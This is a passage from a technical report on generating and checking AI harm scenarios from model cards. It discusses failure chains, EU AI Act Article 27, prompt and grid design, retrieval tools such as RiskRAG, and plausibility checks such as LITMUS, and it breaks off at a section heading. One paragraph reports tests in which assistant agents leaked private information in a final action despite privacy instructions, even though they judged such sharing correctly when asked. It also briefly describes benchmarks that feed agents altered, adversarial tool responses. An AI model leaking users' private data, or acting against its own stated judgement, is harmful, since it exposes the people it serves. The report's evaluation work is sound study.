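| Output | The model returns a low risk score | Run it on recordings of people with diagnosed depression, and compare how often it misses those who mask it and those who don't | Never show therapists a reassuring score |
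| Human decision | The therapist sees the score and skips the suicide screening | Stage mock appointments with an actor, half with a low score and half with none, and count the skipped screenings | Make screening compulsory at every first appointment |
| Consequence | The student leaves without support and gets worse | Check records for later crises among students who had no screening | Contact every new client within a few days |

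Blocking any one of these links stops this particular route to harm. Compulsory screening looks like the best choice here, since it doesn't depend on the model being right. It ensures that someone asks the student about distress, though a student who hides it from a camera may also hide it from a therapist.

Zhao and colleagues already have most of this structure, but they apply it late, when judging the stories. Their language-model judge uses a checklist that favours stories tracing what the AI did, how people acted on it and what harm resulted. The generator is not given this checklist when it fills in the failure trajectory. Moving the wording into the field definition would take no extra work.

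Separate links also let a tester hold the early events fixed and study a later one. Shao and colleagues did this with software. They extended each seed into a short story, then into a trajectory, a record of an assistant's actions and what it found, such as calendar entries. They removed the last action, usually sending a message, and had each model supply its own. Every model started from the same record, so the comparison isolated the last action.

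GPT-4 leaked private information in about 26% of these cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. The cases were designed to make leaks likely, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing the information was acceptable, and this finding is more useful for scenario testing. People may show a similar gap between answers and actions. In a survey, therapists would probably say they would never skip a screening, so the test in the table has them conduct mock appointments instead.

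Some failures have fewer than four links. If an assistant sends John's email by itself, no human decision comes between the output and the harm, and abusive text can hurt a reader immediately. Here the writer should enter "none" for the human decision, to record that there is one less chance to catch the error. Other failures need an extra link. In the boiler scenario, following the ranked order does harm only because the queue takes days to clear, so the backlog needs its own line. If a failure harms several people in different ways, each person needs a separate chain from the point where the effects on them begin to differ.

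### What the fields leave out

Even a well-written set of seven fields lacks five things that someone assessing a real system would want to know.

**Frequency of use.** Without this field, the same scenario could describe a counselling service that runs MoodCapture at 20 first appointments a year or at 5,000. The service can get the number from its booking system.

**Severity.** The potential-harm field gives the kind of damage but not how bad it is, how many people it affects or whether they can recover. In the published seed, the student "continues to spiral", which could mean a failed term or a death.

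**Existing safeguards.** If the counselling service already requires suicide screening, the therapist in the scenario is breaking a rule, and the trajectory should explain why. Golpayegani reviews an impact assessment template that uses the five concepts from Annex III to describe the system's use and also has a section for mitigation measures.

**The outcome without AI.** A therapist with no score might have screened the student, or might have been reassured by the smile just as easily. Only the difference between the outcomes with and without AI counts against the system. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) proposes a use-case summary that describes the situation before AI and explains why a solution without AI isn't good enough. The requirement for an explanation came from discussions with certification bodies.

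Each statement in a scenario should be labelled with its source, rather than each field as a whole. Zhao and colleagues print the MoodCapture seed twice. In one version, models based on facial expressions "may underperform" for people who suppress emotion. The other version omits "may" and so presents a guess as a fact. A source beside the claim would have made the change easy to spot.

The first four of these additions should stay blank unless a document supplies them. A brainstorm needs only the original seven fields and a note of what is invented. Someone planning tests should also add the existing safeguards, or they may test for a failure that the service already prevents. An impact assessment needs all five additions.

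### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some other deployers, such as banks and insurers. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services, so a university or a housing association could be covered.

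The duty doesn't apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

Even then, only systems with a use listed in Annex III will need the assessment, and the repairs ranker may not have one. MoodCapture might count as a medical device, and such products can become high-risk by a separate route that Article 27 doesn't cover. The seed doesn't contain enough information to decide. The legal list is still a useful comparison, because a university using a similar system could have to produce this document.

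Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, begins with the deployer's own processes. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27* summarizes most of the other contents. As adopted in 2024, the article also requires the period and frequency of use.

| Article 27 asks for | Closest scenario field | What the corrected MoodCapture seed offers |
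|---|---|---|
| The deployer's processes that use the system | AI user, context | Partial: one appointment, with no account of how the service normally works |
| Period and frequency of use | None | Nothing |
| Categories of people affected | AI subject | One student |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Potential harm, failure trajectory | One harm, with no probability or severity |
| Human oversight | None | One example of oversight failing |
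| Measures to take if the harm occurs | None | Nothing |

The scenario is most useful for the specific risks, where answers on official forms tend to be vague, but even there it covers only one case. To describe a category of affected people, the service would need scenarios about other students, such as one with facial paralysis or one whose camera works badly in a dark room. It would also have to consider the opposite error, in which a high score sends a healthy student into an unwanted crisis interview.

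A service should probably record the expected benefit, the outcome without AI and the source of each claim, even though Article 27 doesn't require them. The deployer has to notify the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of the results, and the regulator could reasonably ask where a statement about Southeast Asian students came from.

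## Generating scenarios from the card

After the card is audited and the fields are defined, the next step is to write the prompt. Its wording can shape the scenarios more than the card does, because it largely determines what goes wrong and for whom, while the card supplies the model's name and purpose.

### From one card to ten scenarios

Zhao and colleagues published their full scenario prompt. It opens with an instruction to convert a model card into varied scenarios from daily health and well-being, each exploring how the system could cause harm or how someone could misuse it. Five guiding questions follow, in outline:

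1. What can the system do for daily health and well-being?
2. Who operates it, whom does it affect, and who else is involved?
3. In what everyday situation, realistic or fictional, does someone use it, and what do they do with the result?
4. Why might this use be problematic or ethically harmful?
5. Which symptoms or behaviours might the system misread because of someone's background or identity?

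The prompt then sets out a fixed format with the seven fields and the ethical reason, each with a short hint. The hint for the AI user suggests a caregiver or doctor, and the one for potential harm suggests an unfair result or a privacy risk. The prompt ends with a request for ten "dynamic and diverse" scenarios, followed by the card. GPT-4o returned ten scenarios for each of the 38 product ideas, or 380 in all.

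The template takes only the card's title, overview, description and intended use. It has no slot for limitations, test results or out-of-scope uses. This mattered little for Zhao and colleagues, because their machine-written cards had no test results to leave out, but with a real card the loss would be serious. The prompt would include the repairs ranker's purpose, sorting requests by urgency, but not the fact that its accuracy on short messages is unknown. The generator could therefore produce the boiler failure only by chance.

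Anyone reusing the prompt should therefore add slots for the missing sections and for any deployment documents. They also have to remove the references to health, or the housing association will get scenarios about its tenants' well-being. The prompt should include instructions to leave unsupported fields blank and to cite the statement that supports each claim.

### What the wording decides in advance

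All 380 scenarios should contain a harm, because the instruction requires one in each. If the association runs this prompt on two repairs rankers, one with excellent test results and one with none, it will get ten harms for each. You therefore can't tell which ranker is safer from the number of harms or the share of scenarios that end badly. This doesn't matter in a brainstorm, where the participants came to think about harm, but it would be badly misleading to report to a board that "all ten scenarios ended in harm".

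The fifth question steers the generator towards a particular kind of harm by presupposing that the system misreads people because of their background. The MoodCapture seed fits this pattern, as do other examples in the paper. In one story, an app called DeepHeart flags a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes. His job is strenuous but involves few steps, and the app doesn't account for his healthy traditional diet. In another, a caregiver acts on DeepHeart's alerts by changing her aunt's meals, and the new meals clash with the food the aunt grew up with.

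These harms are plausible and easy to overlook, so they are worth asking about. But the resulting scenarios can't show that cultural misreading is the main danger of consumer health AI. For example, Gluroo, the carbohydrate estimator, could fail because sauce hides the rice in the photo, and none of the five questions covers that kind of failure.

*LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025; since revised with runs from August 2026) measured this kind of effect in finance. It had language models write recession scenarios for the G7 countries, varying the country, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model also received retrieved economic data or news. Wording accounted for more of the variation in severity than any other factor. The main set of prompts specified a range for the fall in growth, and removing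 that range made the recessions written by one model, GPT-5.6-luna, 1.6 percentage points milder. The retrieved material mattered only where the prompt left the size of the shock open. The effect is harder to measure in harm scenarios, which have no equivalent of a growth figure, so a reader could easily mistake severity that comes from the prompt for severity that comes from the model.

Two control runs would show how much the prompt contributes to the harm in the scenarios. In the first, we would ask for an ordinary day's use instead of harm and count how many scenarios still include harm. In the second, we would keep the original prompt but supply the card of a nearly harmless tool, such as one that sorts holiday photos by colour. If the scenarios for that tool also describe severe harm, the severity comes from the prompt.

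Another method is to generate the ordinary case first and then change it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, a language model reads an agent's instructions and list of tools, then writes things a user might want, the user's messages and realistic tool responses. These form a "happy path" in which nothing goes wrong. A second stage alters the tool responses to produce an adversarial version.

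For the repairs ranker, the ordinary case might be a tenant who describes a burst pipe in forty words and sees an engineer that afternoon. In the variant, the tenant describes the same burst pipe in six words. A reader can compare the two and see which change causes the trouble. The generator can also report that the change made no difference, which the original prompt doesn't allow.

### Batches and grids

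Zhao and colleagues use the simplest design, requesting a batch of scenarios in a single prompt. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) does the same on a larger scale. It gives several language models a description of CrossConnect, a system that matches event participants to exchange ideas, and requests 25 incident scenarios from each. Much of the prompt consists of instructions to avoid faults such as generic lists and too much focus on security.

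A batch takes only one request, and the model has some chance of avoiding repeats because the earlier scenarios are in the same reply. However, the model also determines which people and situations appear. Zhao and colleagues' prompt doesn't list settings or patient groups to cover, so the variety depends on how GPT-4o interprets "diverse". Ten scenarios about the repairs ranker could easily include five elderly tenants in winter and no one who writes long emails.

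A grid removes that choice. Someone lists the users, subjects and contexts beforehand, and the generator writes a scenario for each combination. Two users (a repairs coordinator and an out-of-hours contractor), three kinds of tenant and two contexts (a normal week and a cold snap) make 12 cells. One cell might pair the contractor with a tenant who writes long emails, in a normal week. A batch generated without a grid could easily omit such a dull combination, even though a mention of gas in the last line of a long email could go unnoticed.

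The best evidence for fixing combinations comes from household robots. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 situations, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays nearby. Its software picks out the risk factors, in this case the child and the delivery, and looks up their physical properties in a list written by experts. The prompt then requires a hazard that arises only because both factors are present. For example, the child darts out, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the stop throws hot soup over the child. The 48 situations led to 365 hazard scenarios.

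Chen and colleagues compared this method with a plain prompt and with one that made the model reason step by step about objects, movements and consequences. Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems scored 108 of the scenarios from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Their average scores for how well the scenarios uncovered rare or hidden risks were 7.26 for the fixed combinations, 6.43 for the plain prompt and 5.29 for step-by-step reasoning. In one case the step-by-step version described slipping six times in different words. The reviewers called such output "correct nonsense". A language model used as a judge did not detect the problem and ranked the step-by-step scenarios above the plain ones. It also scored scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the human reviewers did.

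This is encouraging for grids, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The winning method had both fixed combinations and the experts' list of physical properties, while the other two had neither, so some of the gain may come from the added knowledge. The scores also varied widely, with standard deviations above two points for all three methods.

Varying the people in a grid doesn't guarantee varied failures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes sets of 30 scenarios about people seeking support, in which no two people may share both an occupation and a cultural background. Under this rule, a nurse from Lagos and an accountant from Oslo count as different even if the same thing goes wrong for both, so the pipeline also rejects scenarios whose structure or content duplicates an earlier one. A grid should vary details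 that could change the outcome, such as the length of a tenant's message.

A grid can also force the generator to write about something the system can't do. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether chatbots stay within an assigned role, handles this with a rule in its planning prompt. If a scenario depends on the AI having special access or knowledge, such as another student's grades, it must state that the AI has it. The same rule would help with model cards. A scenario in which the repairs ranker ignores a tenant's three earlier complaints makes sense only if the ranker has access to them, and nothing in its card suggests that it does.

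A grid's main weakness is that it contains only what its designers thought of. If nobody lists support workers who write on behalf of tenants, no scenario will include one. Generating a small batch of unrestricted scenarios before drawing up the grid is an easy way to find rows that would otherwise be missed.

### Retrieval from cards and incidents

Retrieval gives the generator real documents about similar systems, so its predictions of what might go wrong depend less on the model alone. The most developed example is Rao and colleagues' RiskRAG, which produces risk reports rather than seven-field scenarios, though each risk could be the starting point for a scenario. RiskRAG draws on the 2,672 Hugging Face cards that have their own risk text and on 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures.

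RiskRAG works in six steps:

1. It takes the description of the new model and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the cards and incidents whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
3. GPT-4o extracts individual risks from them, writes each as a short phrase beginning with a verb, and sorts them by type. It also adapts risks to the new model or drops those that don't apply.
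4. ExploreGen suggests uses for the model, and RiskRAG keeps the four likeliest and matches each risk to a relevant use.
5. GPT-4o extracts ways to reduce the risks from the similar cards and matches those too.
6. RiskRAG ranks the risks, placing them higher if they apply to more uses or have already caused harm in a recorded incident.

For the repairs ranker, the second step might find another text classifier whose developer warned about messages longer than 128 tokens. The association would then have a specific reason to test long messages, which its own card doesn't mention. A risk from a similar model's card is only a hypothesis about the new model, so the association should label it as one in the scenario.

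Rao and colleagues checked whether RiskRAG could recover the risks that developers had reported themselves. They took the 267 most downloaded cards in their collection, 215 of which turned out to list usable risks, and gave RiskRAG only the model descriptions. A retrieved risk counted as a match if its wording was close enough in meaning to one on the card, according to an automatic similarity score. With Linq-Embed-Mistral, the embedding model they eventually chose, the results were:

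| Similar cards retrieved | Share of the card's own risks found | Share of retrieved risks that matched the card |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 32% |
| 10 | 75% | 20% |
| 15 | 78% | 15% |

Rao and colleagues settled on ten cards. At that setting, RiskRAG finds three-quarters of the risks on a card, but four out of five of its suggestions don't match any risk listed there. This mismatch partly reflects gaps in the cards. When Rao and colleagues read the output for the ten most downloaded models, they judged most of the additional risks relevant. For Google's flan-t5-large, a text generator, RiskRAG added hallucination and unsupported languages to a card that mentioned only biased training data and harmful content.

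The retriever may not need a computationally demanding embedding model. An older method based on word counts did about as well as Linq-Embed-Mistral, scoring 75% and 21% at ten cards. After reading the outputs, Rao and colleagues still preferred the embedding model because its risks covered a wider range and suited the models better.

Relevance is harder to establish. Three of the researchers rated it an average of 4.75 out of 5 across eight models, but they were rating their own system. They say they couldn't recruit enough outside experts on specific models. They also report that RiskRAG mistakenly warned that a model would create misleading images, when that model only describes images in words.

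### What the RiskRAG studies found

In the first user study, 50 AI developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary card. They imagined using a text-generating model in hiring, and wrote an email asking their manager to approve it. Most (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. On a five-point scale, they rated the report 4.46 and the card 3.40 for covering a wide range of risks, and the report 4.08 and the card 3.08 for offering clear ways to reduce them.

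There was no statistically significant difference in how easy the risks were to understand or in how relevant the report was to the use in question (4.27 against 4.04). The relevance result is disappointing for scenario generation, since linking risks to particular uses was one of RiskRAG's main aims. The findings also call for caution because all 50 participants were men working in the United States.

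The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for a media company, either to describe photographs or to write subtitles. They explained their choice, read about a related incident along with a risk report, and then chose again. Everyone did this once with a RiskRAG report and once with ordinary cards.

| | Developers | Designers | Media professionals |
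|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the RiskRAG report | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| Explanations better with RiskRAG | Yes | Yes | Slightly, not significant |
| Confidence after reading either report | Fell | No significant change | Fell |

Three of the researchers scored the explanations for the risks and remedies they mentioned and for how well they weighed the trade-offs. With RiskRAG, developers did better on all three measures, and designers did better on risks and trade-offs. Both groups changed their choice of model slightly more often after a RiskRAG report than after an ordinary card (82% against 76% for developers, 70% against 62% for designers).

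Rao and colleagues interpret the fall in confidence as a sign of more careful thinking, and note that it was larger with RiskRAG. But the difference between the two kinds of report wasn't statistically significant, so this part of their argument is weak. Participants' comments support the interpretation better, since several wrote that past incidents had made them more cautious.

These studies show that people can make good use of a structured report with more risks and remedies than the usual card contains. They don't show that retrieval was responsible, because the reports also had a new layout, a heatmap and a ranking, and neither study included a report that GPT-4o had written without retrieved documents for comparison. That comparison would be the most useful one for somebody deciding whether to build a retriever.

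Retrieval is still useful in an impact assessment because it links each risk to a document that a reviewer can open, which prompting alone can't do. But the scenarios inherit the collection's gaps and biases. As Rao and colleagues point out, an incident database that over-represents some failures will raise their ranking. Retrieved incidents also can't serve later as an independent check on the scenarios, so the generator's log should record which incidents it used.

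### Pipelines that start from other documents

Several recent projects generate scenarios or tests from documents that describe a system's job more fully than a model card does. Their methods would be easy to apply to model cards.

The closest match comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, began with a one-page worksheet and discussions with 17 experts from US financial services. The experts described real uses, which the team grouped into six, including support for call-centre staff and the preparation of reports on suspicious transactions. Claude Sonnet 4 then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three stages:

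- a title and a one-sentence description
- the users, the people affected, the intended outcomes, the benefits and risks, and the measures of success
- a full narrative and an objective for the people who will test the system

The researchers reviewed the output after each stage and adjusted the prompts before continuing. This saves time because a bad idea takes seconds to reject when it is one sentence long and several minutes when it is a page. Because industry experts took part, the scenarios describe uses that people in the industry already have or want, which can't be established from a card alone. But the scenarios also reflect the experts' caution. The experts discussed only internal uses, such as a tool for employees, and none that dealt directly with customers. Choong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet formally tested their checklist for deciding when a scenario is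 ready to use.

A generator that receives a 300-page system card will probably keep drawing on the same few striking passages. *MANTRA* (2026) presents a method that avoids this, developed for the procedural manuals that AI agents have to follow. Software splits the manual into chunks at its headings, and a language model finds the cross-references between the chunks. The pipeline then samples groups of linked chunks and generates scenarios from each group separately. With a system card, this would give a finding on page 180 the same chance of producing a scenario as one in the summary.

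*SpecEval* (2025) works statement by statement through the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish for how their models should behave. A language model expands each statement into a few scenarios and each scenario into test prompts, so a tester can trace every failed test back to one statement. The audit in this report already splits a card into single statements, which could be expanded in the same way. A limitation such as "English training data only" could lead to scenarios about a tenant who writes in Polish, one who mixes two languages, and one who relies on a translation app.

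Some pipelines divide the work among several AI agents. *Supporting software engineering tasks with agentic AI* (2026) uses six to turn a software specification into test scenarios for people to carry out. A supervisor agent assigns the tasks, and the specification and finished scenarios are kept in separate files so that they don't fill its working memory. This setup makes sense for a long specification in which every detail needs a test, but it would be too elaborate for a three-line card.

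### Settings to choose and record

Two people can start from the same card and get very different scenarios because of settings that neither wrote down. At a minimum, the record should include these:

| Setting | A reasonable choice | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two from different developers | Exact version and date of use |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | The provider's default, with repeated runs | The value actually sent |
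| Batch size | One scenario per request for a grid, ten for a brainstorm | Number requested and number returned |
| Examples in the prompt | None, or several with different kinds of harm | Their full text |
| Earlier outputs | Hidden at first, shown later to fill gaps | Which ones the model saw, and in what order |
| Source card | The audited version | Version, date and a copy |

Examples need particular care because a generator may imitate them. The prompt from Zhao and colleagues contains no complete scenario, but even its short hints suggest a doctor as the user and privacy as the harm. Showing the model earlier outputs helps it avoid repeats, but each scenario then depends on those before it, so counting repeated failures no longer shows clearly what the generator tends to produce.

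Researchers can no longer always choose the temperature. Zhao and colleagues ran their open story-writing models at 0.1, which makes the output nearly repeatable. Soleimani found that the GPT-5 family accepts only a temperature of 1, so researchers cannot use 0.1 with those models. The finance pipeline therefore logs the settings it actually sent, along with the model version, the dates of use and a hash of the prompt templates. The hash is a short code that changes whenever the text does, so any later edit can be detected.

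Even with a full record of a run, repeating it won't reproduce the same scenarios. When Soleimani repeated a run with identical settings, the individual scenarios differed, but the overall estimates of portfolio losses barely changed. Anyone generating scenarios from a card should therefore run the whole set at least twice, because the kinds of harm that appear in both runs are the ones the generator produces consistently.

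Using two models to write scenarios helps only if both write for the same cells. The pipeline with 30 scenarios per set used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its first four topics and GPT-5.4 for the other three. That was enough for its purpose of checking whether the tested models behaved consistently regardless of which model wrote the scenarios. But the results can't be used to compare the two writers, because they never worked on the same topic.

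### A procedure that keeps the rejects

The procedure below combines a grid with retrieval and writes the ordinary case first. It suits an impact assessment or a test plan. For a brainstorm, a single batch of scenarios is usually enough.

```
docs   = card + deployment documents        # save copies and versions
cells  = (user, subject, context) list      # written by people
config = model version, temperature sent, prompt text,
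         examples, batch size, earlier outputs shown

for each model:
  for run in 1, 2:
    for each cell:
      seeds  = retrieve similar risks and incidents
      normal = generate(docs, cell, "an ordinary use")
      draft  = generate(docs, normal, seeds,
               "Change one thing. Trace input, output,
                decision and consequence. Give a source for
                each claim or mark it INVENTED. Leave unknown
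                fields blank. If no harm follows, write NONE.")
      save normal, draft, cell, run, seeds, config

for each saved draft:
  if draft is NONE:              status = "no harm found"
  else if a required part is missing,
       or a cited source does not exist,
       or the system lacks the access it needs,
       or it repeats an earlier draft:
                                 status = "rejected" + reason
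  else:                          status = "for human review"

delete nothing; save each human edit as a new version
count drafts by status, reason, cell, model and run
```

"Required part" here means the capability, the AI user, the AI subject or any of the four links of the failure. A draft should not be rejected for a blank severity field. The final human review matters more than the automatic checks. *AutonomyLens* (2026), a testing system for autonomous vehicles such as drones, treats everything a language model writes as a proposal and keeps scenarios as versioned records that people can inspect and change.

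Rejected drafts are worth keeping, although most people discard them. A filter may reject a scenario as strange when it is merely unfamiliar, and a repairs coordinator might recognise it. The rejection rate also shows how selective the filter is. In the finance study, the automatic checks rejected 0.2% of the scenarios from GPT-5.6-luna and 11.4% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model. Soleimani sensibly concludes that a filter that accepts nearly everything is a guardrail rather than a screen, and does not claim that the accepted scenarios are realistic.

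The "no harm found" drafts are just as useful. If the generator returns NONE for 30 of 48 cells, the assessor can see which uses it covered without identifying a harm. If it never returns NONE, even for the tool that sorts photos by colour, the prompt probably still requires it to describe a harm.

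## Checking whether each scenario is supported and plausible

Drafts that pass the automatic filters still need a closer reading. A filter can confirm that a cited source exists, but not that it supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues had judges compare finished stories for qualities such as coherence and engagement, and a story can do well on both while misdescribing the model. Four questions apply to the scenario itself:

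1. Are the fields consistent with one another?
2. Does the card support the capability?
3. Could each link in the failure happen?
4. Does any outside evidence bear on the harm?

This order saves work. The first check takes a minute and needs only the scenario, while the last can take an afternoon of searching. The earlier checks rule out harms that depend on something the model can't do, so nobody spends an afternoon researching them.

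### One scenario, four checks

Suppose the generator returns this draft for the repairs ranker. A tenant writes forty words in Polish about black mould in her son's bedroom. The model ranks the request last and closes it. Five weeks later her son, who has asthma, goes to hospital with a severe attack. The AI user is a repairs coordinator and the AI subject is the tenant. The context is a wet November, with 300 requests waiting and staff who answer 100 a day.

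The fields are inconsistent because the harm falls on the son, but the AI subject field leaves him out. The MoodCapture seed had a similar fault, with the student in the AI user field. Software can catch simpler faults. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) count a scenario as invalid if it lacks a field, uses a value outside the permitted list or ends in the wrong outcome. Including examples in the prompt improved validity by about 52% relative to a prompt with none. Checks of this kind would not detect the son's omission from the AI subject field.

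In the second check, the reviewer finds that the card supports ranking requests but not closing them, and that it lists deciding whether a repair goes ahead as out of scope. The reviewer therefore deletes "and closes it". A housing association could still set up other software to close the lowest-ranked requests, but that would be the association's decision, and the scenario would have to state it separately.

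That deletion causes a problem at the third check. Staff who answer 100 requests a day clear a queue of 300 in three days, so a message can wait five weeks only if new requests keep going ahead of it. If about 100 arrive each day and nearly all of them rank higher, staff may never reach the message. The reviewer adds the arrivals to the context and asks the association for the actual daily number.

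For the fourth check, medical research on damp housing and asthma is relevant to the last link, but it is not evidence that the model ranks Polish messages low. To find out whether it does, a tester could send the ranker 50 urgent requests in English and the same 50 in Polish, then compare the rankings.

The reviewer can now mark each statement as "stated", "inferred" or "invented". "Stated" means the card contains it. "Inferred" means it follows from the card with an added assumption, which the reviewer writes down. Everything else is "invented", including anything that depends on an invented statement.

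| Field | Corrected scenario | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ranks written repair requests by urgency | Stated |
| AI user | A repairs coordinator at a housing association, who reads requests in ranked order | Inferred, assuming that "housing staff" includes this job |
| AI subject | A tenant who writes in Polish, and her son, who has asthma | Invented |
| Context | A wet November; 300 requests waiting, 100 answered and 100 new ones each day | Invented |
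| Expected benefit | Staff read the most urgent requests first | Stated |
| Potential harm | The boy needs hospital treatment for an asthma attack | Invented |
| Input | Forty words in Polish about mould in the boy's bedroom | Invented |
| Output | The model ranks the message near the bottom | Inferred from "English training data only", assuming that unfamiliar text ranks low |
| Human decision | The coordinator works from the top and never reaches it | Invented |
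| Consequence | The boy sleeps in the room for five weeks and has an attack | Invented |

Only two of the ten lines come straight from the card. The inferred output needs the most attention, because the card doesn't specify how the model ranks Polish messages, and the model might just as well rank them all as urgent.

### Could each link happen?

*SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis in the car industry, reports that language models often identify the main malfunction but leave out conditions that make it dangerous, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. The models also frequently misjudge whether the driver could have avoided the harm. Car makers use this "controllability", along with exposure and severity, to determine the required safety level, so one wrong judgement can change the level.

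A reviewer can ask the same two questions about any scenario: which conditions have to hold, and who could still step in? In the mould scenario, most parents would phone the association well before five weeks. The draft doesn't explain why this parent doesn't, so the reviewer should either add a reason or shorten the wait.

Past events are the best evidence that a link is possible. Mascia and colleagues turn this into a score, using reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A scenario has *p* possible causes and one result. For each group size *k*, they count the groups of *k* causes that have occurred together with that result at least once (δₖ), and divide by the number of possible groups of that size. Plausibility is the sum:

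π = δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)

Take an emergency landing with two suggested causes, icing and a failed navigation unit. If each appears in past reports of emergency landings but the two never appear together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a maximum of 2. A single report with both would raise it to 2. (The paper also prints a version that divides the total count by 2ᵖ − 1. It gives different values, so anyone reusing the score has to pick one.)

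The score counts one precedent as much as a thousand, and Mascia and colleagues state that it measures plausibility, not probability. The score suits aviation, where decades of reports record causes under standard headings. A new use of AI may have no precedents, in which case a low score would reflect a lack of records rather than an implausible scenario.

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz asks how anyone can justify a prediction that something is merely possible. As Curry (2019) summarises his answer, a possibility is verified if somebody has shown that it is possible, and unverified if nobody has shown it to be either possible or impossible. A low ranking for a Polish message is unverified until someone runs the 50 pairs. A reviewer should keep unverified links, labelled as such, and reject only those that conflict with known facts, like the five-week wait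 in a three-day queue.

### How LITMUS looks for evidence

The fourth check is the slowest, and Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, have automated part of it. Their tool takes a description of an AI use and searches the web for evidence that a particular type of risk applies to it. It works in five steps:

1. **Pairing.** The tool combines the use with one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. For the repairs ranker, this might give "Unequal performance across groups is a risk in ranking tenants' repair requests".
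2. **Splitting.** A language model breaks the sentence into smaller claims about parts of the use. In an example about voice commands in cars, one claim covers the commands in general and another the language understanding behind them.
3. **Retrieving.** The tool runs a Google search for each claim and collects passages from research papers, policy documents and industry articles.
4. **Scoring.** It classifies how each passage bears on the claim, then combines the passages in a probabilistic model to estimate how likely the claim is to be true given that evidence.
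5. **Applying a threshold.** The overall score is the share of smaller claims that the evidence supports. Above 0.5 the verdict is "supporting", and otherwise it is "contradicting".

If a short description splits into two claims and the evidence supports only one, the score is exactly 0.5 and the last step rejects the risk. Each pair of use and risk takes two or three minutes to check on a laptop, so checking one use against all 24 risks takes about an hour.

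To test the tool, Tirupathi and colleagues needed pairs of uses and risks where they already knew whether the risk was relevant. They took 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a language model rewrite each as a generic use, as if nothing had gone wrong yet. The risk recorded for the incident counted as relevant. Since no database lists risks that don't apply, they had ChatGPT write 120 pairs with irrelevant risks, five for each risk type. They ran every pair twice, once with a sentence asserting the risk and once with a sentence denying it, and compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

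| | Sentence asserts the risk | Sentence denies the risk |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 120 no-risk pairs, GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 55 |
| False alarms in 120 no-risk pairs, LITMUS | 33 | 11 |
| Missed risks in 200 incident pairs, GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0 |
| Missed risks in 200 incident pairs, LITMUS | 4 | 23 |

GPT-OSS-120B and LITMUS did about equally well when the sentence asserted the risk. When it denied the risk, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly reported a risk in 55 of the 120 no-risk pairs, and LITMUS in only 11. LITMUS is still sensitive to the wording, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it isn't. Switching from assertion to denial cut its false alarms by two-thirds but raised its missed risks from 4 to 23. The F1 score doesn't reveal this change because it combines both kinds of error and is 0.91 for either wording. The paper also reports 94% accuracy for LITMUS on the denials, but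 the counts give 89%, against 83% for GPT-OSS-120B. Anyone using the tool should run both wordings and read the evidence wherever the verdicts differ.

A clearer advantage of LITMUS is that, like RiskRAG, it cites documents it has retrieved. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B and found that only a third had the title of a real paper, and fewer than a fifth had the right author, year, venue and link.

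### Why half the warnings can be wrong

In the test, 200 of the 320 pairs were relevant. The share will usually be much lower in practice, because someone who checks one use against all 24 risk types may find that only five or so apply. Precision, the percentage of warnings that are correct, depends heavily on the share of pairs that are relevant.

Suppose an assessor checks 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are relevant. With the asserting sentence, LITMUS found 98% of the relevant risks, so it would find 196 of the 200. It also raised false alarms on 33 of 120 no-risk pairs (27.5%), so it would raise 220 among the other 800. Only 47% of the 416 warnings would be correct.

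| Share of pairs that are relevant | Precision, asserting sentence | Precision, denying sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5%, as in the test | 86% | 94% |
| One in five | 47% | 71% |
| One in twenty | 16% | 34% |

A share of one in five isn't far-fetched for machine-written hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an evaluation of four leading language models on a standard hazard study for industrial processes, in which only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

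Low base rates have caused the same problem in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The model gave false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis, but so few patients had sepsis that 88% of its alerts were wrong. It also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

LITMUS misses far less than that, at least with the asserting sentence, so its warnings are a reasonable list of things to review, but someone should read them before including them in an impact assessment.

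### Where the verdicts go wrong

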